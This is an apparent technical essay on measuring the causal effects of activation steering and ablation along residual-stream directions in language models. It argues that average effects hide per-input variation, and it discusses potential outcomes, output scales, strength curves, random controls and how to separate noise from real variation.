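# Average and per-input causal effects of residual-stream directions in language models

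## What an average effect leaves unsaid about single inputs

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by editing the numbers the model computes while producing an answer, leaving its weights and the prompt unchanged. Researchers use it to adapt models with little compute. They also use it to test whether a pattern of internal activity represents a behaviour, such as refusing a request or flattering the user. If it does, adding more of the pattern should produce more of the behaviour. The usual evidence is an average over tens or hundreds of inputs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* that earlier work had mostly looked at such aggregates, so nobody knew how reliable the change was from one input to the next. An average can be accurate without describing the effect on any of the inputs that went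 into it.

### The residual stream and its directions

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, for each token position. Every layer reads that vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. The running total is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write one layer's contribution as a sum, which in words comes to:

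h after the layer = h before the layer + attention output + MLP output

Attention carries information between token positions, while the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at a single position. Layers only add to the vector, so what one layer adds stays in the total unless a later layer cancels it, and an edit made at a middle layer reaches every layer after it. In Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, the vector has 8,192 entries and passes through 80 layers.

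A direction is a fixed vector in this space that researchers take to stand for a concept or behaviour. The commonest recipe for finding one is a difference of means:

v = (mean of h over examples with the behaviour) − (mean of h over examples without it)

Subtracting one group's average activation from the other's cancels whatever the groups share and keeps any systematic differences, including unintended ones. Tan and colleagues gave a model questions with two options, "(A)" and "(B)", recorded the activation at the answer token with each option filled in, and averaged the differences over the dataset. They randomised which letter carried the behaviour, since otherwise the direction might have encoded little more than the letter. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, sorted examples by what the model did. Given 100 mildly awkward requests, Llama-3.3-70B asked a clarifying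 question on 42 and did something else on the other 58. The direction was the mean activation just before the clarifying questions minus the mean just before the other replies, computed on half of the requests, leaving the other half for testing.

The direction is therefore already an average before it is used for steering. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that directions computed from 5 to 30 examples varied widely from sample to sample, while those computed from 200 to 500 were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). A mean becomes stable as the sample grows even when the individual differences behind it point in widely varying directions, so this stability does not show that the individual differences agree.

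### Steering and removal

Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

The multiplier α is the steering strength, and a negative α steers the model away from the behaviour. Studies differ on nearly everything else, including where they add the vector and how long it is after scaling. Tan and colleagues added it at the last token position of one layer, while Jalal-Kamali added it at every token position of layer 40. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, kept the scaled vector to between 1% and 5% of the activation's length, whereas Jalal-Kamali's longest had length 12 in a layer where the median activation had length 12.1. So an average effect is always specific to a strength, a layer, a choice of token positions and a set of inputs.

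Removal, or ablation, deletes the part of the activation that lies along the direction. With u as the direction rescaled to length one, and h · u as the amount of it that the activation contains, the operation is:

h′ = h − (h · u)u

Jalal-Kamali applied this at all 80 layers, because after a removal at one layer the later ones could write the component back.

Plain steering adds the same shift to every input's activation, so the results vary only with the starting activation and how the later layers process the shift. Removal subtracts each activation's component along the direction u, so the amount subtracted varies between inputs, and an activation with no such component is unchanged.

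Any large enough disturbance will change some outputs, so careful experiments repeat the intervention with a random direction of matching size. Khan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only a text's scores along eight emotion directions, and it predicted whether a tweet was positive or negative with 88.66% accuracy in one small Qwen model and 90.70% in another. Yet removing the space spanned by those directions lowered the models' own accuracy by only 2.39 and 1.10 percentage points more than removing a matched random space. Information that a classifier can read out of the residual stream may therefore contribute little to the model's own answer. These accuracy changes are also net figures, in which tweets the model newly got right offset tweets it newly got wrong.

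### One input and the average

Let yᵢ be some measure of the output on input i. For a question with two possible answers the common choice is the logit difference: the model's raw score for the answer showing the behaviour minus its raw score for the other answer. The per-input effect is

Δᵢ = yᵢ(with the intervention) − yᵢ(without it)

and the average effect over n inputs is

A = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ) / n

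Braun and colleagues define the effect of steering on a prompt this way. An input is reversed when its Δᵢ has the opposite sign to the intended one. The mean steered score minus the mean unsteered score also equals A, so an experimenter can report an average effect without comparing the two runs input by input.

Suppose three experiments with 30 inputs each. The numbers are invented, the unit is the logit difference, and the intended effect is positive.

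| Set | Per-input effects | Average | Moved as intended | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 30 inputs at +1 | +1 | 30 | 0 |
| Concentrated | 3 inputs at +10, 27 at 0 | +1 | 3 | 0 |
| Mixed-sign | 20 inputs at +3, 10 at −3 | +1 | 20 | 10 |

If the two answers start out equally likely for every input, an effect of +1 raises the probability of the behaviour's answer from 50% to 73%. An effect of +3 raises it to 95%, −3 lowers it to 5%, and +10 raises it to nearly 100%.

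People tend to summarise such results roughly as "this direction controls the behaviour", which is close to fair for the uniform set. The direction shifts every input's score by a similar amount, though the shift is too small to change the answer for an input that began well below zero. But a uniform effect on the score could still be an effect on something other than the intended behaviour. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) describes a test that holds the intervention fixed and changes only how the answer options are encoded. On NormBank, a dataset about social norms, the steering effect followed the answer index used when the direction was extracted more than it followed the meaning of the label.

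In the concentrated set, the direction decides the answer on three inputs and has no effect on the other 27. A claim that the direction decides the answer would therefore need to specify the kind of input it applies to, and identifying that kind would be most of the scientific work. The experiment gives no evidence that the direction contributes to the model's behaviour on the other 27 inputs.

In the mixed-sign set, the direction has a strong effect on every input, so in one sense it matters more than in the uniform set. But which way it pushes depends on the input, and "controls" is the wrong word for a direction whose effect reverses on a third of inputs. Such reversals also occur in practice. Braun and colleagues found positive average effects alongside reversals on about a third of their test inputs.

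Reporting the standard deviation alongside the average would help only a little. The standard deviation is 0 for the uniform set, 3 for the concentrated set and about 2.8 for the mixed-sign set. Readers could tell from it that effects vary between inputs, but could barely tell the concentrated set from the mixed-sign set, and those are the two that most need separating.

If no single effect exceeds a maximum M, a positive average effect A guarantees that at least a fraction A/M of the inputs moved the intended way. With an average of +1 and a maximum of +10, that is at least one input in ten, and it is exactly one in ten when those inputs each moved by +10 and the rest did not move. Logit differences have no natural maximum, so the guarantee is often of little use for them.

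### Three claims behind one number

Researchers use a single average to support at least three different claims:

- The direction matters somewhere: on at least one input, changing it changes the output.
- The direction matters for most inputs: more than half of them move the intended way.
- The direction acts the same way on each input: every effect has the intended sign and, on a stricter reading, about the same size.

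A nonzero average effect that clearly beats the random control shows that the direction matters on at least some inputs. A direction can also matter on every input and still have an average effect of zero, if the effect is +3 on half of them and −3 on the other half. The uniform, mixed-sign and concentrated sets all have an average effect of +1, but the direction matters on most inputs only in the first two, and it has the same effect on every input only in the uniform set. The average therefore can't show whether a direction matters on most inputs or affects them all equally.

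Jalal-Kamali's experiment lets us check the claim that a direction "controls" a behaviour, because the behaviour is a yes-or-no label and the counts are recoverable. Llama asked a clarifying question on 20 of the 50 test requests without steering, and on 43 with the strongest positive push. The effect on each request can only be +1, 0 or −1, so this rise of 46 percentage points guarantees that at least 23 requests changed as intended. The published significance level matches the result of McNemar's exact test, which the experiment used, for 23 changes in the intended direction and none in the other. No request therefore reversed, and the strongest push changed 23 of the 30 requests that had room to change. At half that strength the net gain was only 10, which does not show that steering changed most of those 30 requests.

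Removing the direction gave slightly less consistent results. On the same 50 requests, 14 lost their clarifying question, 2 gained one and 34 kept their label, for an average effect of −0.24. The two reversals may be noise, since removing a random direction also changed four labels. When Jalal-Kamali swapped the halves, 18 requests changed as intended and none changed the other way. The paper's conclusion that the direction controls the behaviour and carries most, but not all, of it seems about right for this behaviour in this model. The support for that conclusion comes from the counts of which requests changed, because the average rates alone would have been consistent with many reversals.

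How much per-input detail researchers need depends on what they want to use the direction for. Someone explaining a mechanism can begin from the weakest claim, that changing the direction can change the output, which one solid case is enough to show. A general account of how the model produces the behaviour needs the effect to be the same across all the inputs it covers. If the average comes from effects that are concentrated in a few inputs or differ in sign, that would suggest that several mechanisms are at work.

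Even if steering had the same effect on every input, that would not show how the model normally produces the behaviour. Barez and colleagues treat successful steering as evidence of causal influence but warn against taking it, by itself, for a mechanistic explanation. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) gives a concrete reason for this caution. Shih and colleagues steered two models towards simple language tasks, including English-to-Spanish translation, with vectors built from prompts that demonstrated the task correctly. They compared this with copying in the activations from a correct prompt at the chosen layer and every later one. Steering achieved 54% of the effect of copying in Qwen and 82% in Llama. But the vectors were 77 and 26 times as long, respectively, as the change that correct demonstrations typically made at that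 layer, and the effect almost vanished when the vectors were shrunk to that typical length. The steered models apparently reached the right answer in a way they do not normally use.

Each percentage is the mean effect of steering over 64 prompts divided by the mean effect of the yardstick, so the same percentage can reflect very different findings about a mechanism. If the yardstick had worked equally well on every prompt, 54% could mean that steering had about half the yardstick's effect on each of the 64, or all of it on 35 and none on the rest.

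Someone who uses steering in practice cares less about its mechanism than about whether each effect has the right sign. They can usually tolerate effects of uneven size, but a large success on one input doesn't make up for a reversed effect on another. Tan and colleagues' standard is a shift in the desired direction "for all inputs". In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) argue that steering belongs beside fine-tuning and prompting as a way of adapting models. Their definition of reliability includes stable behaviour under input variation, and they judge from the literature that steering by activation differences meets that standard. Tan and colleagues, counting input by input, had called it unreliable for many behaviours. They had also already faulted several of the studies that Ostermann and colleagues cite in steering's favour for not examining how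 the effect varies between inputs.

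## Measuring the effect on one input

The per-input effect Δᵢ compares two outputs for the same input, a pair that most sciences can never obtain. Imbens and Rubin, in *Causality*, give the example of someone deciding whether to take an aspirin for a headache. An hour later, the headache could be gone only if they took the aspirin, only if they didn't, in both cases, or in neither. Someone who takes the aspirin and feels better can't know whether it cured the headache or had no effect because the headache would have gone anyway.

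Statisticians call the two results potential outcomes, because each would occur under one treatment but only one does occur. The idea comes from crop trials. Splawa-Neyman, in *On the Application of Probability Theory to Agricultural Experiments* (1923, translated by Dabrowska and Speed), gave each plot of land a potential yield for every variety of crop, although a plot grows only one. Rubin (1974), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies*, applied this kind of reasoning beyond randomised experiments. Nobody can observe the effect on a single unit, because that would require observing both outcomes on it. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

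The usual workaround is to treat some units at random, leave the others alone and subtract the untreated group's mean outcome from the treated group's. This estimates the average effect without observing any unit both with and without treatment. Holland warned that if effects vary a lot, the average may be irrelevant to the one unit someone cares about, "no matter how carefully we estimate it". *Using Individualized Treatment Effects to Assess Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (Sechidis, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that even the "individualised" effects of modern medical statistics are averages over patients who share the same measured characteristics.

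A randomised trial cannot even measure how much the effects vary. Let s₁ and s₀ be the standard deviations of the treated and untreated outcomes, and r the correlation between the two outcomes of the same unit. Then

variance of the effects = s₁² + s₀² − 2r·s₁·s₀

We can estimate s₁ and s₀ from the trial, but not r. If s₁ and s₀ are both 2, the effects could all be identical (r = 1), or they could have a standard deviation of 2.8 (r = 0) or 4 (r = −1). Neyman found the same r in the formula for the error of a difference between two average yields. He advised setting it to 1 because no experiment could estimate it.

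### Running the model both ways

With a language model, r can be computed directly. The experimenter runs the model on the same input twice, first without the vector and then with it added, and records the logits each time. *Language Models as Causal Effect Generators* (2024) relies on the same property to simulate data in which both potential outcomes are visible.

Holland allowed for exceptions of this kind. One unit can supply both outcomes if its untreated outcome doesn't depend on when it is measured and the first run doesn't affect the second. A light switch seems to meet both conditions, though for physical objects these are assumptions. A model with fixed weights meets them by construction if each run starts from a fresh context. Imbens and Rubin generally argue against treating one object at two times as the same unit, because a person may grow less sensitive to aspirin or have a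 worse headache in the evening. Neither reason applies to fixed weights and a fixed string of tokens.

The pairing can still be inexact, because the same weights may give slightly different numbers on a different serving system. Jalal-Kamali therefore included a run at strength zero, which measures any drift between the weights used for steering and the system that produced the original responses.

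### When the output is sampled text

A model computes the same logits every time for a given input, but its text usually varies because it samples each token at random from the probabilities those logits give. A steered and an unsteered response can therefore differ by chance. Suppose a model refuses a request half the time, with or without steering. If we sample one response of each kind, only one of the two will be a refusal half the time, even though steering has no effect.

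Greedy decoding removes sampling randomness by always choosing the most probable token, so any difference between the steered and unsteered responses is due to the steering. The measured effect is then exact, but it covers only one possible response with steering and one without. A single changed token early on can alter the rest of the response, and a shift in probability that never changes the top token doesn't show up in the text.

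The alternative is to define yᵢ as the probability that a response to input i shows the behaviour, and to estimate it by repeated sampling. The error shrinks as the number of samples grows. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) drew 32 completions per strength in an experiment with 12 prompts. They point out that sampling can hide a real shift when the behaviour remains too rare to appear in the samples. For example, if steering raises the chance of a behaviour from 0.1% to 1%, there is about a 70% chance that it will appear in neither 32 unsteered responses nor 32 steered ones.

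### The output measure

Holland defines the effect of one treatment, relative to another, on a unit, as measured by some variable. Changing any of these four parts changes the effect. In steering, the unit is the input, and the experimenter chooses the two treatments and the variable.

The choice of measure matters more than it may seem to. If only two answers are possible and d is the logit difference, the probability of the behaviour's answer is

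p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

This curve is steep in the middle and flat at the ends, so the same shift in d has very different effects on p:

| Probability before | Logit difference before | Probability after a shift of +1 | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −4.60 | 0.027 | +0.017 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.731 | +0.231 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.961 | +0.061 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.996 | +0.006 |

The change in probability at 0.50 is about 37 times the change at 0.99, although the direction changes the logits of both inputs by the same amount. Someone who plotted only probabilities might conclude that the direction works on inputs that start near 0.50 and fails on those that start near 0.99.

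The logit difference is the better scale for explaining what a direction does inside the model. The model computes each logit as a weighted sum of the final residual vector (after rescaling it), so shifts add up without reaching an upper limit. Probability is the better guide to practical consequences, because users see answers rather than logits. For example, a rise in the logit difference from 5 to 8 looks large but changes fewer than one sampled answer in a hundred.

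The average effect can even have opposite signs on the two scales. If one input starts at p = 0.50 and its d shifts by −1, and another starts at p = 0.99 and its d shifts by +3, the average effect is +1 in logits but about −0.11 in probability. Each input's effect has the same sign on both scales because p always rises with d. The number of reversed inputs is therefore also the same, which makes it more robust to the choice of scale than the average.

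That holds only when p is normalized over the two answers. Over the whole vocabulary, steering can move probability to a third token. If the two answers start at 0.45 each, and the intended one ends at 0.30 and the other at 0.10, the logit difference has risen by 1.1 even though the intended answer has become less likely. Reporting the two answers' combined probability would show this loss to other tokens.

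Answers longer than one token also need an adjustment for length, because a longer string tends to have a lower total probability. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) studies models that name a former office-holder although they can name the current one when the prompt includes a date. Since names differ in length, the paper compares their mean log-probability per token.

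Many behaviours, such as refusal and flattery, have no fixed answer to score, so a judge, now usually another model, has to read each response and label it. These labels come closest to measuring the behaviour people care about, but they are coarse. Under greedy decoding, an input whose label almost changed gets the same result as one that the intervention did not affect at all. The judge's mistakes also become part of the measured effect.

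### One strength or a curve over strengths

An effect measured at one strength is easy to interpret and is what a user needs once they have settled on that strength. But it doesn't show whether an input that didn't respond would have responded at twice the strength. To find out, the experimenter has to repeat the run at several strengths, which produces a curve for each input.

The standard summary of such a curve is its slope. Tan and colleagues, as Pinto (2026) recounts in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, measured logit differences at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, in steps of 0.5, and fitted a straight line. Because those strengths are symmetrical around zero, the slope for a single input comes to

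sᵢ = (sum of α × yᵢ(α) over the seven strengths) / 7

where the 7 is the sum of the squared strengths. The unit is logits per unit of steering strength. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) fits the line to the mean scores of a whole test set. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also scores each input separately and reports the fraction with a slope of the wrong sign. The mean of the separate slopes equals the slope of the mean scores when every input goes through the same strengths, so scoring inputs separately costs nothing and keeps the variation.

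A slope draws on all seven measurements, and if the curve is straight it describes the effect completely. Bent curves are another matter. These invented inputs all have a slope of exactly 1:

| Strength | −1.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | −1.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| One-sided | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overshooting | −2 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | −1 |

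Steering can suppress the behaviour on the one-sided input but cannot promote it. On the overshooting input, moderate steering works well, but the strongest steering reverses the effect. Someone who wanted more of the behaviour would treat these inputs quite differently, but they could not learn this difference from the slope.

It is less clear how often real curves bend within such a narrow range. According to Pinto, Tan and colleagues chose the logit difference partly because it responds fairly linearly, and they found similar overall trends when they varied the range. This is decent support for using the slope to summarize a dataset, but a minority of inputs could still have badly bent curves.

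Taimeskhanov and colleagues offer a theory of what causes the bending. They analyse a simplified transformer that stores one vector per prompt and converts it to logits with a single linear map. Adding αv to that vector adds α × m(z) to the logit of each token z, where m(z) is the same for every prompt. The logit difference between two tokens therefore changes linearly with α, at the same rate on every input.

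The probabilities still change nonlinearly with steering strength. A token becomes more likely as long as its m(z) exceeds the average of m over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. Stronger steering raises that average because it moves probability towards tokens with a high m. The probabilities of most tokens therefore rise, peak and then fall, and the strength at which they peak depends on the prompt's starting probabilities. The probability of a whole concept, summed over its tokens, follows an S-shaped curve. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found the peaks, and mostly S-shaped curves, in real models too. The exceptions included cases where punctuation marks became the most probable tokens and the text degenerated.

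So effects on probability can vary between inputs even when the direction changes every input's logits in the same way. But differences in logit slopes, including the reversals that Braun and colleagues found, must come from something the simplified model leaves out. The obvious candidates are the layers after the intervention and the rescaling of activations.

Rescaling also limits how far a curve is worth following. Real transformers bring activations to a standard size before using them. Once αv dwarfs the original activation, the rescaled vector points along v whatever the prompt was. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, with every prompt position steered, the logits approach values that depend only on the direction. If C is the resulting output measure, the per-input effect approaches

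Δᵢ = C − yᵢ(without steering)

At that point, the effects differ only because the inputs had different starting scores. An input that started above C would count as reversed, even though its content no longer affects the steered output.

### The strength an input needs and the largest effect it can show

Pharmacologists distinguish a drug's potency, meaning how small a dose works, from its efficacy, meaning how much the drug can do at any dose. Steering curves that level off allow the same distinction. A common form is

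Δ(α) = E / (1 + (m/α)ᵏ)

where E is the plateau, m is the strength that produces half of it, and k sets the steepness. Suppose k is 2 for two inputs. One has E = 2 and m = 1, the other E = 10 and m = 3. At strength 1 both show an effect of exactly 1. At strength 6 the first has reached 1.9 and the second 8. A single reading at strength 1 can't separate an input that has little more to give from one that needs a harder push.

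Pinto shows how much confusion this can cause. Pinto steered refusal in ordinary chat and inside an agent scaffold, where the model works through a task in a loop with tools and format instructions, then varied the strength over about 200 prompts in each setting and fitted S-shaped curves. With a direction that increases refusals, Gemma-3-12B reached half its effect in the agent setting at 62% of the strength it needed in chat, and Qwen2.5-7B at about 63%. Llama-3.1-8B needed about 21% more strength in the agent setting, but that result is less certain because its interval includes zero when Pinto leaves out the highest strengths. The fitted plateaus in the two settings differed by at most 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1.

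The ratio of the agent effect to the chat effect at a single strength depends heavily on which strength is chosen. It went from 10.05 to 0.84 for Qwen and from 0.07 to 1.11 for Llama, so either model could look more or less responsive as an agent than in chat. At some strengths both ratios were close to 1 (1.00 for Llama, 1.04 for Qwen), which hid the opposite shifts in the strength the two models needed.

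These curves describe groups of prompts. Pinto used greedy decoding and scored each response as a coherent refusal or not, so a single prompt's curve can only jump between two values. The group's smooth curve mostly reflects how many prompts have jumped by each strength. If prompts jump once and stay there, the curve's midpoint is the strength by which half of the prompts that will ever jump have jumped. The distinction between potency and efficacy should carry over to single inputs with a finer measure such as the logit difference, but Pinto did not test that. Testing it would take some work, because Pinto's rule for fitting a midpoint requires at least five strengths that span at least a factor of four and lie on both sides of the midpoint.

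A fitted curve can also give a badly wrong midpoint. In OLMo-2-7B, the agent's response rose to almost its full height at strength 30 and vanished at 43 because the text had become incoherent. The fit included this collapse, which put the midpoint at 37, a strength that Pinto never ran. By that estimate, the agent needed 20 units more than the chat model, but in the raw data it crossed the halfway level about 4 units earlier. Pinto excluded the case. Checking the text at every strength would catch most failures of this kind.

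Strengths are also not comparable between models. The highest strength in Pinto's sweeps was 4,096 for Gemma and between 13 and 77 for the others. Dividing by the typical length of each model's activations reduced the spread in chat midpoints from 479-fold to 22-fold, which is still large.

### No intervention or a random direction

Holland insisted that an effect is always relative to some alternative. Comparing a steered run with an unsteered one shows what steering will do on this input, which is what a user wants to know. A researcher who wants to know whether the direction itself matters needs to compare the steered run with one steered along a random direction instead.

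Much of the change from adding a direction can come from disturbance alone. Hossain and colleagues built a direction from the average shift that a date in the prompt causes, and added it on questions where the model preferred the outdated office-holder. Across four models, this switched 29–62% of the answers to the current office-holder, but random directions of the same length switched 18–31%. Any disturbance large enough to reverse the initial preference counted as a success, so without the random directions as a control, all the switches would have been attributed to the date direction.

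Song, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer*, had a more awkward result. They picked out internal features that were active when a model solved maths problems in English, and amplified them while it worked in other languages. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on 311 problems changed as follows:

| Language | No steering | Chosen features | Random features |
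|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 49.20% | 52.41% | 46.84% |
| Thai | 48.23% | 49.20% | 47.80% |
| Vietnamese | 48.23% | 51.77% | 52.30% |

Only the Korean result is reasonable evidence that the choice of features mattered. The Vietnamese gain looks slightly better than the Korean one when compared with no steering, but it disappears when compared with the random set of features.

On a single input, one random direction is a poor control, because it will raise the output measure on some inputs and lower it on others. For a small push, the effect on input i is roughly α(gᵢ · v), where the gradient gᵢ lists how fast the output measure changes with each entry of the activation. Over many random directions of the same length, these effects average to zero, and their typical size is α|gᵢ||v|/√d, where d is the number of entries. Whether Δᵢ is unusual for that input therefore depends far more on the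 spread of the random effects than on their mean. At larger strengths the approximation fails, and random vectors may shift the output measure consistently one way just by degrading the output.

Measuring the spread of random-direction effects usefully takes more than five directions, the minimum Pinto used per case. With five, a real direction that was no better than random would still have a larger effect than all of them one time in six. Reducing that chance to one in twenty takes nineteen random directions. Pinto also warns against using the largest of the five effects to estimate a random direction's effect, since the maximum overstates it. The random effect can either be subtracted from the real direction's effect or kept as a separate check. Pinto kept it separate, and when the study did subtract it, three of the eight results changed in sign or status.

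### Token positions and layer

Adding the vector only at the last token position suits a measurement on the next token. Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the edit doesn't change how the model processes the earlier text. Taimeskhanov and colleagues added the vector at every prompt position, which lets later layers also pick up the shift from all the earlier tokens. Song and colleagues steered only the tokens that the model generated, so that it would read the problem without steering. This adds the vector again at each new token, so a long answer receives more steering than a short one, and two inputs at the same nominal strength may have received quite different interventions.

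The layer where the relevant information has the most influence is not always the best place to add a fixed direction. To find that layer, Hossain and colleagues copied in the activation from a run whose prompt included a date. Copying changed 72–85% of the answers at the best layer, which was late in the network, and almost none at an early layer. But when they added their fixed direction at the early layer, it recovered at least as many answers as at the late layer in all four models. In Mistral, it recovered 45% at the early layer and 32% at the late one.

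Copying gives each input an activation computed for that input, while a fixed direction shifts every input by the same average. Hossain and colleagues found that the fixed direction tended to do better at layers where the date moved different inputs' activations in nearly the same way. The similarity of those shifts was about 0.95 at early layers and 0.45 at the best layer for copying, where 1 means identical directions. So a layer that is good for finding where a model makes a choice can be a poor place to apply the same vector to every input.

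The experimenter should choose the layer and strength on inputs separate from the test inputs and then hold them fixed. Hossain and colleagues set the strength on one group of questions and tested it on questions about other organisations and countries. If they had picked the best setting for each test question after seeing the results, the effects would have looked larger and the reversals rarer, even for a random direction.

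## Separating real variation from noise and describing it

An experiment on 200 prompts gives 200 per-input effects, and they will differ. Some of this variation may be real, because the direction has a larger effect on some prompts than on others. If the model samples its responses, some of it also comes from random sampling. Someone who treats all the variation as real will end up explaining sampling noise as if it were a difference between prompts.

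### Splitting the observed variance

Suppose an experimenter draws K steered and K unsteered responses to each input. The measured effect dᵢ is the share of steered responses that show the behaviour minus the share of unsteered responses that do. It equals the true effect Δᵢ plus a sampling error that averages to zero over repeated draws. Across inputs, therefore,

variance of dᵢ = variance of Δᵢ + average sampling variance

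If the behaviour has probability pᵢ without steering and qᵢ with it, the sampling variance on input i is

[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)] / K

More responses per input shrink the sampling term but leave the variance of the true effects as it was.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses this split to compare two models on the same benchmark questions, and it can also be used to compare a steered and an unsteered run. To estimate the sampling variance, the experimenter puts the observed shares into the formula above and divides by K − 1 instead of K, because dividing by K would slightly underestimate the variance. Subtracting the average of these estimates from the variance of the dᵢ gives an estimate of the true variance. This estimate can be slightly negative, in which case there is no evidence of variation beyond chance.

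The subtraction is still necessary with more inputs. Wang checked this on MATH500, a set of maths problems, using 1,000 real answers per problem as the truth. With five answers per problem and no subtraction, the estimated variance was still off by about 70% at 2,000 resampled problems.

Splitting the responses in half gives the same information without a formula for the sampling variance, which helps when a judge scores responses on some other scale. The experimenter randomly splits each input's responses into two halves and computes the effect in each. The errors in the two halves are independent, so the covariance between the two sets of effects across inputs estimates the variance of the true effects. If r is the correlation between the two sets, true effects account for a share 2r / (1 + r) of the variance in the effects computed from the full data.

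Both methods need at least two steered and two unsteered responses per input. This conflicts with the most efficient way to estimate the average, which is to spread a fixed number of responses over as many different inputs as possible, with one steered and one unsteered response per input.

The share of the spread due to chance depends on the sampling temperature, which sets how random the choice of tokens is. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found that differences between questions accounted for most of the spread at a temperature of 0.2, and sampling noise accounted for most of it at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same. Across benchmarks, sampling noise was typically the larger part at temperatures between 0.7 and 1. Wang was comparing models on right-or-wrong answers, so the proportions may differ for steering, but the total spread alone isn't enough to tell how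 much of it is real.

### Identical effects that look reversed

In a hypothetical set of inputs, steering raises the chance of the behaviour from 45% to 55% on every input. The true effect is always +0.10, so it doesn't vary or reverse between inputs. The experimenter draws ten steered and ten unsteered responses to each input and counts how many in each group show the behaviour.

A steered response shows the behaviour with probability 55%, and an unsteered response lacks it with probability 55%. If either result counts as a success, the 20 responses behave like 20 tosses of a coin that lands heads 55% of the time, and the steered count minus the unsteered count equals the number of successes minus ten. The input looks reversed if there are nine successes or fewer, which happens 25% of the time, and tied if there are exactly ten, which happens 16% of the time. Only 59% of inputs therefore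 appear to move the intended way.

The raw count of reversals is also a poor way to distinguish this set from one where reversals are common. In the mixed set below, steering raises the chance of the behaviour from 45% to 75% on half of the inputs and lowers it from 45% to 35% on the other half.

| | Every input +0.10 | Half +0.30, half −0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Inputs truly reversed | 0% | 50% |
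| Inputs that look reversed | 25% | 32% |
| Variance of measured effects | 0.050 | 0.086 |
| Part due to sampling | 0.050 | 0.046 |
| True variance | 0 | 0.040 |
| Correlation between halves | 0 | 0.31 |

The true share of reversed inputs is 0% in the first set and 50% in the mixed set, but the apparent shares differ by only seven percentage points. The variance split separates the two sets much better. It also helps to select the inputs that look reversed in one half of the responses and average their effects in the other half. In the first set that average is +0.10, the same as for all the other inputs. In the mixed set it is about −0.04.

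The share of inputs that look reversed falls slowly as more responses are drawn. With 100 responses of each kind per input, about 7% of the inputs in the first set would still look reversed, and getting that share below 1% would take about 260 of each kind. Separating true variance from noise also requires many inputs. With 100 inputs and ten responses of each kind per input, the estimated true variance has a standard error of about 0.007, so an estimate of zero would still be compatible with a true standard deviation of 0.1, which is as large as the average effect.

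### Reversals measured on logits

Braun and colleagues measured logit differences, which don't depend on sampling, so sampling noise can't explain the reversals they found on about a third of their test inputs. The sampling term in the variance split is zero, and the variance of the measured effects is the true variance for those inputs and that vector.

Exact effects also vary between inputs in other kinds of intervention. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured how much individual connections inside GPT-2 small, an early language model, contribute to its answers on simple language tasks. When they computed the effects exactly for each input, the standard deviation across inputs was often close to half the mean. When they used a popular shortcut that estimates the effects from gradients, the standard deviation was often larger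 than the mean. If the effects followed a bell curve, about 2% of inputs would have negative effects under the exact method, compared with at least 16% under the shortcut. Estimating steering effects from gradients, instead of running the model twice, could also make some effects falsely appear to reverse sign.

### Wording and the examples behind the direction

An exact logit difference is measured on one string of tokens, and rewording the string can change it. Whether that change counts as noise depends on the claim. The change doesn't matter for a claim about that string alone, but a claim about the question the string expresses should hold when the question is phrased differently.

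Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) show in *Compared to What?* how large this source of variation can be, although they edited prompts rather than activations. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of 919 medical questions when they swapped the patient's gender, and changed 14.1% of its answers when they only paraphrased one sentence.

In another experiment they applied four kinds of edit to 100 patient descriptions and asked two Llama models three yes-or-no questions about each, giving 24 combinations of edit, question and model. They drew ten answers to each original and each edited prompt. To estimate how much two sets of ten would differ by chance, they pooled the 20 answers and reshuffled them 10,000 times. The edits changed the answers by more than this sampling noise in 14 of the 24 combinations, but in only two of those 14 did they also change them by more than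 a paraphrase of matched length. The two comparisons used different statistics, which may account for some of the drop. Even so, an effect larger than sampling noise can easily be no larger than the effect of rewording.

A steering experiment can treat wordings as another kind of repeated draw. The experimenter writes several paraphrases of each question, measures the steering effect on each one, and assigns half of the paraphrases to each half of the split. The covariance between the halves then estimates only the variation between questions. If the effect reverses under only one phrasing, the question would look like a reversed input in an experiment that used only that phrasing, but the reversal would add little to this covariance.

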